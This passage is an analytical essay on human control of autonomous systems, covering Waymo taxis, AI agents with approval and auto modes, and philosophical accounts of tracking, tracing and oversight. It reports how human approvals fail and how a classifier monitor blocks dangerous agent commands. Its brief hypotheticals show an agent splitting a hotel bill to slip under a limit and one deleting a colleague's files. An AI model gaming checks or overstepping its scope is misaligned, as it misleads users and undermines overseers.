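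They are right that strategic direction doesn't put the passenger in control of the driving, though it does give her control over where she goes. The passenger in a taxi with a human driver has much the same control, and nobody would blame her if the driver illegally passed a school bus. A court or an accident investigator would want to know who controls the manoeuvres, because those are what injure people.

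Responding to the driver at the operational level isn't enough for human control either, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio show with the 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. The car would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal. But he also planned to arrive safely, and the car did nothing to carry out that plan when he stopped paying attention. It could have slowed down and stopped after he ignored its warnings. They conclude that more human intervention doesn't always mean more human control. More automation can increase control if engineers design it to serve what the relevant people want.

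### A scale of reasons

People constantly want conflicting things from a car, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a scale for sorting their reasons. A proximal reason, such as an intention to brake now, is close to the car's behaviour. A distal reason is further away, usually earlier in time and more complex, and affects the car only through more proximal ones. A plan to get home is more distal than an intention to turn left, and a traffic law is more distal still. Drivers and passengers typically supply the proximal reasons, and governments the distal ones.

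Only the order matters, so a long delay doesn't change anything. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, her signal may take 14 minutes to arrive, but her intention to turn is still the most proximal reason for what the vehicle does.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer a simple policy that an engineer could build on this scale:

1. Act on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one.
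2. Among the reasons that pass this test, act on the most proximal.

In an invented example, a driverless taxi is behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The passenger is late for a train and has pressed a button to request a faster trip. The law requires cars to leave a gap of at least 1 metre when overtaking a cyclist, and the taxi's designers have added a safety margin that raises this to 1.5 metres. The passenger's haste is the most proximal of the three reasons. The designers' margin is more distal, because they chose it long before this trip and for every cyclist, and the traffic rule is the most distal.

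| Gap the road allows | Passenger's haste | Designers' margin | Traffic rule | Result | Who could change it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | Overtake | Wait | Wait | Waits | Nobody |
| 1.2 m | Overtake | Wait | May overtake | Waits | Designers |
| 1.7 m | Overtake | May overtake | May overtake | Overtakes | Passenger, designers or lawmakers |

The last column assumes that the car wouldn't overtake if the passenger had time to spare. At 1.2 metres the designers control the manoeuvre, because the car would overtake if they cut their margin to 1.1 metres, and neither the passenger nor the lawmakers could make it overtake by acting alone. At 1.7 metres any one of the three could have made the car wait. If the road widens 300 metres further on, the designers' extra half-metre delays the passenger by about 22 seconds, because the car follows a cyclist at 15 mph instead of driving at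 30.

So several people can control one movement of one car without any of them steering, and a slightly wider road can change which people have that control. The steering definition can't account for this.

One weakness of the scale is that a more distal reason isn't always more important. Suppose a child runs out and the car can avoid her only by crossing a solid white line. The reason to swerve is proximal and the rule about the line is more distal, so by the first step of the policy the car must not swerve. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reply that the duty not to kill people is more distal than any rule about white lines. But the engineer then has to choose which distal reason takes priority, and she can't use distance to decide.

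They present the policy as only one possibility and accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow. In one of their stories, a man called John wants to drive past a crash on his way home. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help the victims. The car responds to the law of rescue, but many people would prefer one that left the decision to them.

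### Delegation and the control paradox

In *The Control Paradox*, the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci observes that people often hand a task to a machine to gain more control over the outcome, and then fear that they have lost control by handing it over. He finds the same pattern in politics, where voters delegate power to representatives to be governed better, and then feel powerless. He argues that we need a better understanding of delegation, because delegating a task is compatible with controlling it.

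Delegation is only sometimes compatible with control. The captain on the bridge keeps control of her ship because she can see what the helmsman does and give him a new order. Someone who hands her savings to a stranger and never hears from him again has also delegated a task, but has lost control of it.

The passenger comes somewhere in between. She can change her destination or have the car pull over, but she can't judge how well it is driving until something goes obviously wrong. Even so, Waymo says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, a passenger who wants to arrive unhurt is more likely to do so in a Waymo than in an average car.

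The Waymo does not give her more control of the driving. Her safe arrival is someone else's achievement, like the learner's right turn when the instructor turns the wheel. Di Nucci's point fits the company much better, which delegates the driving to software and can watch the results and change them.

### How the company and its regulators control the cars

A taxi firm can train its human drivers, write rules and dismiss the worst, but it can't change how they all react to a school bus. Waymo can try to do that with a software update. According to the NTSB, Waymo told NHTSA in December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. So although nobody at Waymo steers, its engineers have a kind of control over the driving that the managers of an ordinary taxi firm never had.

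The driverless taxi is the strongest evidence that control doesn't require steering. In *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) allow that a designer or someone in a control centre may meet the conditions for control, as well as a driver or passenger. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, which is an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine to perform as intended. Designers secure indirect control by building and testing the machine well.

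A steering theorist might answer that the company controls its service and not the individual car, just as a railway's managers control the timetable while the driver controls the train. But a robotaxi has no driver to control its movements. Its engineers have already chosen how it will respond to a red light, a cyclist or a cone, so both its movements and its timetable depend on their decisions.

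Their control is far from complete. The car in Austin passed the bus a month after Waymo announced the recall, though the agent's answer played a part. A mistake in the software can also appear in every car at once. On 5 November 2026 three Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from freeways until it could show that it had fixed the problem. Waymo suspended all its freeway rides, including those outside California.

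The regulator, too, changed the behaviour of the whole fleet without steering, and did so within a week. Federal officials want a more precise way to do this. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA plans to define the driving skills a driverless car must have and to set tests for them. With such tests, a regulator could make a company correct a fault before anyone encountered it on the road.

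At present, engineers and regulators tend to correct the cars' behavior after something has gone wrong. Waymo's cars had driven through construction zones earlier in the year, and by July the company had already recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips once. It resumed freeway trips, and the problem returned. The engineers and the regulator can control what the cars do next week much better than what a car does in the next two seconds, so the outcome for a road worker in its path depends on what the engineers got right beforehand.

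## Users who approve or direct the work of AI agents

People who use software agents give them a goal and can often choose how much of the work to approve along the way. A passenger in a driverless taxi also sets the goal, by naming a destination, but has almost no say in how the car gets there.

### What an agent does

An agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as email, a calendar or a program that runs code, so it can act as well as answer questions. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts its plan and repeats this cycle until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

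Suppose a user asks an agent to claim her expenses for a business trip. The agent reads the receipts, picks out each amount, chooses a category and submits the claim through her company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may ask her whether to check the company's expenses policy before trying again. Once she agrees, it reads the policy, changes its plan and continues.

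A user can decide beforehand which actions the agent may always take, which need her approval and which it may never take, much as a commander sets limits on a weapon before launch. If every step needs her approval, the work stops whenever she leaves her desk. On the in-the-loop view, she controls everything the agent does under this arrangement, even if she clicks "approve" without reading the requests.

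On the steering view, a user who has an agent fill in an expense form controls it only as far as she directs it. For full control, she would have to tell it which receipt to open, what to type in each box and when to submit the form, and she might as well fill in the form herself. People use agents to avoid working out the steps, so if control required dictating them, nobody could delegate a task to an agent and keep control of it.

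Anthropic's Plan Mode falls between these two. The agent shows the user its whole plan before acting. The user can edit, approve or reject the plan, and can still interrupt once the work has begun.

### How users behave

Most of the published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. For a long time, it asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

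Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. Among those with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

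Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users change from gates to switches as they gain experience. Experienced users who watch the agent as it runs resemble Frankfurt's coasting driver.

The change may have other explanations. The product asked for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting that turns this off. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more help. People who disliked the agent's work may have quit before their 750th session, so the experienced group may be mostly people who trusted it from the start.

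Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% because users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they inform or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

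The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupt it. These questions help a user who isn't watching, but the agent decides when she enters the loop, and it won't ask if it misreads her request without noticing any ambiguity.

How closely a person can watch an agent depends on how long it works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat. Bainbridge put the limit for effective watching at about half an hour.

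### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a way to hand approvals to a classifier, a second program that checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

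Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company made this mode the default on several subscription plans from 14 August. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all such requests turned off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They may judge plans more carefully, though a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command.

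Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused.

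| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. If both had to approve a command before it ran, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Every tester could block commands, but on these figures most of them added almost no protection.

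The company that sells the agent produced these figures in an article defending a change to it. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. Needless blocks waste users' time, so without that number we can't work out the classifier's net contribution the way we could for the reviewers of insurance claims.

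The company's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

### What clicks can't show about understanding

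Three programmers might each approve a command that deletes all their unsaved changes. One knows what it does and wants a clean start. Another reads it carefully but thinks it only hides the changes, and the last doesn't read it. The company's records would contain three identical approvals.

Approval rates are as poor a guide to human control for these users as they were for office reviewers. A user who interrupts an agent has noticed something, even if only that the agent was slow, but she may not understand what she noticed.

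The experiment with the planted command comes closer, because it had a right answer. But a tester who approved the command may not have read it or may not have seen the danger. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They wouldn't forget what a command does within one session, so they were probably paying less attention. Either inattention or a failure to see the danger could explain the low rate at the start. An experimenter could distinguish between the two by asking the testers who approved the command to explain what it would have done.

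Records of use can also make people look less involved than they are, since a programmer may let the agent work alone and then read every line it wrote. They can overstate involvement too. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person was involved in each action by agents that other companies had built, and estimated that a human was in the loop in some way for 73% of actions. Staff who checked Claude's judgements found that it sometimes reported a human where there was none, so the company treats such estimates as upper limits.

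### Oversight and control

A programmer who only reads an agent's code afterwards neither approves nor directs the agent's steps, which raises the question of whether she exercises control or oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for practical measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to prevent future failures.

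In these terms, a request for approval, a list of forbidden actions and a stop button are means of control. Reading a log of what the agent did, reporting accidents and letting people appeal to a human are forms of oversight. Some oversight aims at prevention, such as an alarm that alerts a person when a system behaves oddly, but it depends on control because it works only if the person can then do something about the behavior.

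The boundary between oversight and control depends partly on what we count as the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector oversees it from outside, but if it includes her, she is part of how the factory controls what it ships. They let managers choose between these definitions but insist that managers explain what the supervision is for and how it achieves that purpose.

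A programmer who reviews an AI agent's work can prevent harm only if the outcome can still be changed when she looks. If she reads everything the agent writes before it reaches customers, it seems fair to call her review control of what the company releases. But if the agent has already sent emails or deleted records, she can only discover the harm.

Manheim and Homewood also explain why agents are harder to control than simple machines. Control requires either a person who can judge actions as they happen or limits defined beforehand. Engineers can define the limits for a fuel pump because they can describe nearly every situation it will operate in, but nobody can do that for an agent that will take on almost any task a user types. Companies therefore add a human in the loop to cover what the limits leave out, but she provides only a "veneer of human oversight" if the system isn't built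 to use her judgement.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want rather than from their position or actions. It defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and to achieve them reliably. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. Success by luck doesn't count either, so someone who hopes to win the lottery has no control over winning, even if she wins.

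They separate the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or perhaps an AI, from the system it uses to achieve the goal. The user with the expenses claim is the entity, and her system consists of the agent, the company's software and whatever checking she does herself. Control then has four requirements:

- The entity can set goals, and can change or drop them when circumstances change. The user can decide to pay for part of the hotel herself.
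- The system has a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts, over and over.
- The system has requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the system's parts are sufficiently aligned with the entity's goal. An agent that split the hotel bill in two to slip under the nightly limit would get the claim accepted, but she wanted an honest claim.

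A system has requisite variety if it has an effective response to each kind of disturbance it will meet. The term comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A heating system that can warm a room only in ordinary weather lacks requisite variety in a blizzard, and so does a powerful one that checks the temperature once a day. The table applies this idea to the expenses claim, with invented disturbances.

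| Disturbance | Response that still gets the claim filed correctly | Possible if the user can only approve or refuse? | Possible if she can also edit and give instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters one taxi ride twice | Refuse the second entry | Yes | Yes |
| The agent reads $18 as $81 | Correct the amount | No | Yes |
| The hotel costs more than the limit | Tell the agent to request an exception | No | Yes |
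| The agent prepares 2,000 entries in an hour | Have another program check them | No | No |

A user with two buttons can deal with one of these four disturbances. If she refuses the misread receipt and the hotel bill, she keeps bad claims out of the system but doesn't get her money back. A veto can therefore prevent harm without getting her what she wants. With an editing box she can deal with three disturbances, and she can correct every wrong amount in the same way.

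The last row concerns volume. She could correct any single entry, but not 2,000 in an hour. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files in its August 2026 report on the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reading those messages and files at ten seconds each would take one person more than 190 hours.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). A heater set never to run at full power may fail in a blizzard it could have handled. Control requires effective variety. All 1,053 testers could refuse the dangerous command, so their intrinsic variety was sufficient, but 910 of them approved it. Fatigue, automation bias and indifference all reduce effective variety, because they stop a person from using powers she still has.

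Variety and alignment can also conflict. If the user forbids her agent to contact anyone, it can't embarrass her in front of her manager, but it can't request an exception for the hotel either.

### Whether this account avoids both simple views

For Chin and colleagues, control depends on whether the user reliably gets what she wants, not on whether she approves or steers each of the agent's actions. A user who approves everything unread isn't in control if the agent often makes mistakes, because she won't reliably get what she wants. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep, and a delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time without telling its drivers when to brake. The account also explains why a user might interrupt less and keep as much control as before. From August to December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per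 session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

But good agents are a problem for the account. Suppose the agent gets 99 of 100 claims right and the user approves them all unread. She sets a goal and reliably achieves it, so she seems to be in control, although the agent does all the sensing, deciding and acting. She wouldn't notice the wrong claim and couldn't explain it to an auditor.

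Chin and colleagues can answer that control is always relative to a goal. The user controls whether she gets her expenses back, much as the taxi passenger controls where she goes, but not whether each claim is accurate. That seems right, though it leaves open which of these goals she must control before others can fairly hold her to account for a false claim. The account does require whatever makes the decisions to have a good model of the situation, but the decision-maker can be software. The account therefore explains how people get what they want, which is what Chin and colleagues set out to explain, better than it explains who should answer for the results.

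The account also measures control by the goals of whoever has it. Suppose a user tells an agent to free some space on a shared disk, and it deletes a colleague's files. Most users would say they never wanted that, and because Chin and colleagues allow for unstated goals, their account can say these users lost control. A user who doesn't care about her colleague got exactly what she wanted, so on this account she had complete control. That is plausible in her case, as it was for the indifferent driver. But her colleague needs the agent to respond to his reasons as well as hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires this, while Chin and colleagues' account does not.

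## What a fuller account of control must require

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking gives weight to the colleague's reasons as well as the user's. Later writers have applied the account to surgical robots, smart homes and military drones as well as cars.

### From one mind to people and machines together

Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control concerns a single person, whose way of deciding must respond to reasons and be her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this way of deciding to include machines. They cite philosophers who think that a mind can include tools outside the brain, as when someone relies on a notebook instead of his memory. On their account, a commander, her staff, a weapon's sensors and its software together make up one decision-making mechanism. One can accept this without believing that a missile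 is literally part of anyone's mind, because the commander need only act by means of it.

We can then ask whether the whole mechanism would have led to different behaviour if there had been good reason for it, as Fischer asks about a learner driver's thinking. To make this question precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, a viewer watches Federer serve for the match against Nadal in a Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer had also won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. On Nozick's theory, he doesn't know who won, because knowledge requires a belief that would have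 been different if the facts had been different.

Tracking applies this test twice. The system must respond to the facts, so that it would detect children at a target if they were there and wouldn't report any if they weren't. Its behaviour must also respond to people's reasons, so that it would change course if the relevant people had good reason to want it to.

### The wolf, the husky and the snow

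A system can produce excellent results without tracking what its users care about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work perfectly, but it was only detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies. The table compares this program with one that tracks the animal.

| Photograph | Program that checks for snow | Program that tracks the animal |
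|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Wolf |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Wolf |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | Husky |
| Husky on grass | Husky | Husky |

Suppose a test uses 100 photographs, with 49 wolves in snow, one wolf on grass and 50 huskies on grass. The snow program gets 99 right. If someone uses it at a ski resort, where 50 wolves and 50 huskies all stand in snow, it calls every animal a wolf and gets 50 right. Its 99% score gave no sign of this failure because the test included almost no photographs on which the two programs give different answers.

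Tracking doesn't require perfection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work with probabilities, and say that people may have to decide how reliable a system must be. Tracking also depends on the people who use the system. If a fuel gauge always reads 10% too high, an experienced crew who know about the error can still use it, but a new crew who don't will overestimate their fuel.

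Engineers can therefore improve tracking without changing the machine. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving it a separate lane with no cyclists.

### Whose reasons count

The definition of tracking requires the reasons to be human, moral and relevant in the circumstances, but it doesn't specify whose they must be. A system may ignore its operator at times and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of other people, such as its designers or lawmakers. Which reasons are relevant depends on the setting. A self-driving car should follow traffic law and some unwritten customs of the road, but it needn't follow the laws of war. A robot in a hospital should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop.

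Two people can agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is under control, because they disagree about which reasons it should follow. This makes tracking harder to check than a stop button.

Tracking doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it does what she deployed it to do. This seems right, since otherwise she could defend herself by saying she had no control over it.

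### Tracing a result back to a person

Philosophers use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is responsible for a crash. She may be unable to control the car at the time, but her responsibility traces back to her earlier decision to drink when she knew she would drive. If someone had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases that involve several people and a machine. Among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one person who meets both of these requirements:

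- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame or praise her for those effects.

It matters that the same person meets both requirements. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that its commanders will take responsibility for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack proper training. No one meets both requirements, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

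Understanding the system can be demanding. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and explosive power, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance that the enemy could tamper with its software, the training of its operators, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. A rule that makes her responsible doesn't give her the ability to judge all this.

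In the formal definition, tracing requires only understanding and awareness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later make the requirement much stronger, writing that tracing requires people "who are capable and motivated to take active steps" to prevent unwanted outcomes. An engineer who understands a system and expects to be blamed for it, but has no access to it, would meet the formal definition but not the later requirement.

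### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start with the supervisor instead of the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *Causal power.* She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A disconnected stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
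- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough to tell that there is a risk and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* She can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. She may lose this ability through drugs or lack of sleep, or in a job so dull that a normal person can't keep her mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions.* She intends to reduce risks, with due regard for the interests of everyone affected.

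Competence isn't a separate requirement, because a competent supervisor is one who is likely to have the necessary knowledge and self-control and to use her power well. Fitting intentions needn't be noble. A reviewer who looks for mistakes only because she gets a bonus for finding them still intends to find them. But a racist who oversees university admissions in order to reject highly ranked black applicants lacks fitting intentions, and his oversight would make the results worse even though he could have plenty of knowledge and power.

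The table shows how both accounts relate to the conditions of understanding, timing, capacity and motivation.

| Condition | Sterz and colleagues | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Epistemic access | Part of the definition of tracing |
| Timing | No separate condition | No separate condition |
| Capacity | Causal power and self-control | Only in the later description of tracing |
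| Motivation | Fitting intentions | Only in the later description of tracing |

The table omits tracking because tracking concerns how the whole system behaves, while the four conditions concern a person and her situation. The two are related, though, because a good supervisor can make a system track reasons that the machine alone would miss, as when a reviewer notices that a recommended refusal makes no sense for a particular patient.

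### Whether timing is a separate condition

Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening other conditions. A supervisor with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it, and if she has only a split second to override a decision, she may lack the power to do so. One could therefore say that a person with enough knowledge and power must already have enough time.

Someone can have enough time to understand a problem and enough time to fix it without having enough for both. Suppose a tank in a chemical plant will overflow in 60 seconds. An operator needs 40 seconds to work out which valve to close, and the valve takes 30 seconds to shut. To prevent the overflow, she must start closing the valve within the first 30 seconds, but she won't know which valve to close until 10 seconds later. She therefore never has the knowledge and the power to prevent the overflow at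 the same time.

An inspector who checked the two conditions separately might pass this plant, since the operator can read the instruments in time and the valve can close in time. Under the timing condition, he must add the two times together. This condition is not independent of the others, because the operator fails only if we require her to have knowledge and power at the same moment. It is still worth listing separately because it is easy to miss.

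People can also have enough time for any one case but not for all of them, as happened to the Cigna doctors. For them, the timing condition limits the number of cases, and no redesign of the screen would completely remove that limit.

### What the conditions are necessary for

Someone may prevent an accident by luck, for example by hitting the right switch as she falls. Without luck, a person can prevent harm only if she recognises the danger, has time to respond, is able to change the outcome and is willing to do so.

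She needs less to be responsible for harm. Like the indifferent driver, she doesn't have to meet the motivation condition. Whether she must meet the capacity condition is more controversial. If Fischer is right about the learner whose instructor would have forced the same turn, a person can be responsible for an outcome she had no power to prevent.

Sterz and colleagues describe their self-control condition as guidance control, but it requires a person to be able to take any path open to her, which is closer to what Fischer calls regulative control. That is the right requirement for a supervisor, because she is employed so that things turn out differently if the machine goes wrong. Willingly going along with what the machine was going to do anyway would not achieve that.

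The timing condition requires that a person have enough time before the outcome is settled, which for some machines happens at launch. A person can meet this condition before the harm occurs, as a gunner does before she fires.

### How much of each is enough

The four conditions are together sufficient in the sense that if a person knows which available action would prevent a harm, can take it in time and wants to, she will presumably take it. But this depends partly on how we read words such as "enough" and "effective". The 757 captain over Überlingen seems to meet all four conditions in general, but not for the collision itself, because he had no way of knowing how to avoid it. So for the conditions to be sufficient, we must apply them to one specified outcome and count a power as effective only if the person can know how to use it to change that outcome.

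Sterz and colleagues accept that their conditions are vague but argue that they have to be, because a stop button may be enough for a factory robot and useless for a program that ranks university applicants. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. They call a supervisor effective if she is effective enough for her setting, but they don't specify how effective that is.

Degrees of the four conditions don't simply add up. Suppose we estimate the chance that a supervisor meets each condition when a danger arises, given that she meets the ones before it. (These figures are invented.)

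| Supervisor | Understands | Has time | Has the capacity | Is willing | Average | Chance of preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good at everything | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 32% |
| Excellent but indifferent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |

Both supervisors average 75% across the four figures, but the chance of preventing harm is the product of those figures, so it is zero if any one of them is zero. Even the first supervisor will fail about two times in three. A company would gain nothing by buying better screens for its indifferent staff, because screens improve understanding and the staff already understand perfectly.

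In practice the figures also affect one another. Automation bias, for example, can weaken three of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues list. A supervisor who trusts a reliable machine stops looking for information, so she knows less. If nothing goes wrong for a while, she may also become careless, which they think could be described as either a loss of self-control or a change in her intentions.

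### Control that several people share

A crane driver often can't see where his load will land, so a colleague on the ground watches it and signals to him. Neither can place the load safely alone, but together they can, and it seems natural to say that the two of them control it.

Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility when each meets the conditions separately. They leave out group responsibility for simplicity, but say their definition could be adapted to include it. The crane example suggests adding two conditions, that the signaller's knowledge reaches the driver quickly and reliably, and that the driver has agreed to act on it. Over Überlingen that link was missing. The controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't get through to Zurich, where the controller had the power to act, so nobody had control of the outcome.

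Tracing requires one person to understand the system and be aware that others may hold her to account for it. This requirement is easier to defend if she must understand how the parts fit together and whom to ask about each, because almost no modern aircraft would meet a requirement that one person understand every part in detail. At the crane, somebody needs to know that the driver is relying on signals and that the signaller knows how to give them. The problem between the programmers and the commanders is that nobody checks whether one group's knowledge has reached the other.

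### What counts as a reason

Tracking depends on what a reason is, and Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes two meanings of the word. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, typically a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it is going to rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

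Researchers who apply tracking to particular machines have usually had something like motivating reasons in mind, such as a driver's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp argues this is a mistake. The theory behind tracking is meant to explain why people who act under hypnosis or from an irresistible addiction lack control. An addict does act on her desires, but she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. So if tracking relies on that theory for support, it should concern normative reasons like these.

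The difference between motivating and normative reasons affects what a machine should do. If a driver wants to overtake because she wrongly believes that the road ahead is clear, a car that follows her motivating reasons will pull out, while one that follows normative reasons will stay in its lane, because the oncoming lorry is a reason not to overtake whether or not she has seen it.

A new problem arises because tracking is also supposed to help identify who is responsible. On this view, if a car tracks the driver's reasons, the driver is in control of it. But some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that everyone's moral reasons are ultimately the same. If an action would produce the most happiness, that is as much a reason for the designer as for the driver. If so, the car can't track the driver's reasons rather than the designer's, because they are the same reasons.

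Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of tracking could reject such moral theories, which would be a lot to give up for a theory about machines. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but they would need a new argument for why tracking matters. Or they could drop the claim that tracking shows who is responsible and leave that entirely to tracing. He prefers this last option, which seems the most sensible, but it changes what tracking is for. We would then use tracking to judge whether a machine behaves as it should, and would have to rely on tracing to determine which person, if any, is in control of it.

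We also don't always want a machine to follow normative reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose the money he saved for his child's education. He has strong reasons not to go, but most of us wouldn't want the car to refuse. One remedy is to specify in advance which moral questions a machine should consider, so that a car avoids lawns and pedestrians but doesn't judge where its passenger wants to go.

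### When the reasons don't settle the choice

Even a machine that weighed every relevant reason correctly might not find a best option. Kozlovski discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and it doesn't. Raz thinks many of our choices are like this.

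Some cases are much more serious, such as Kozlovski's examples of an officer who must decide how to punish a mutiny and a doctor who must choose which of two patients receives an organ. Several answers may be reasonable in such cases, and more data or computing power won't reveal which is best. Giving each reason a numerical weight and calculating an answer, as a proximity scale might seem to allow, would create a precision that the reasons don't have.

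This leaves a gap in tracking. A machine tracks reasons if it would behave differently when the reasons differed, but if the reasons permit either patient to receive the organ, the machine satisfies the condition whichever it picks. Suppose it makes 100 such decisions, and the reasons settle 70 of them. In the other 30, it picks the younger patient because a programmer chose that tie-breaking rule without much thought. Each of these 30 decisions is reasonable, but together they amount to a policy of favouring the young, which no doctor or hospital adopted. The machine has tracked every reason, yet nobody has controlled those 30 decisions in the way that matters to the patients.

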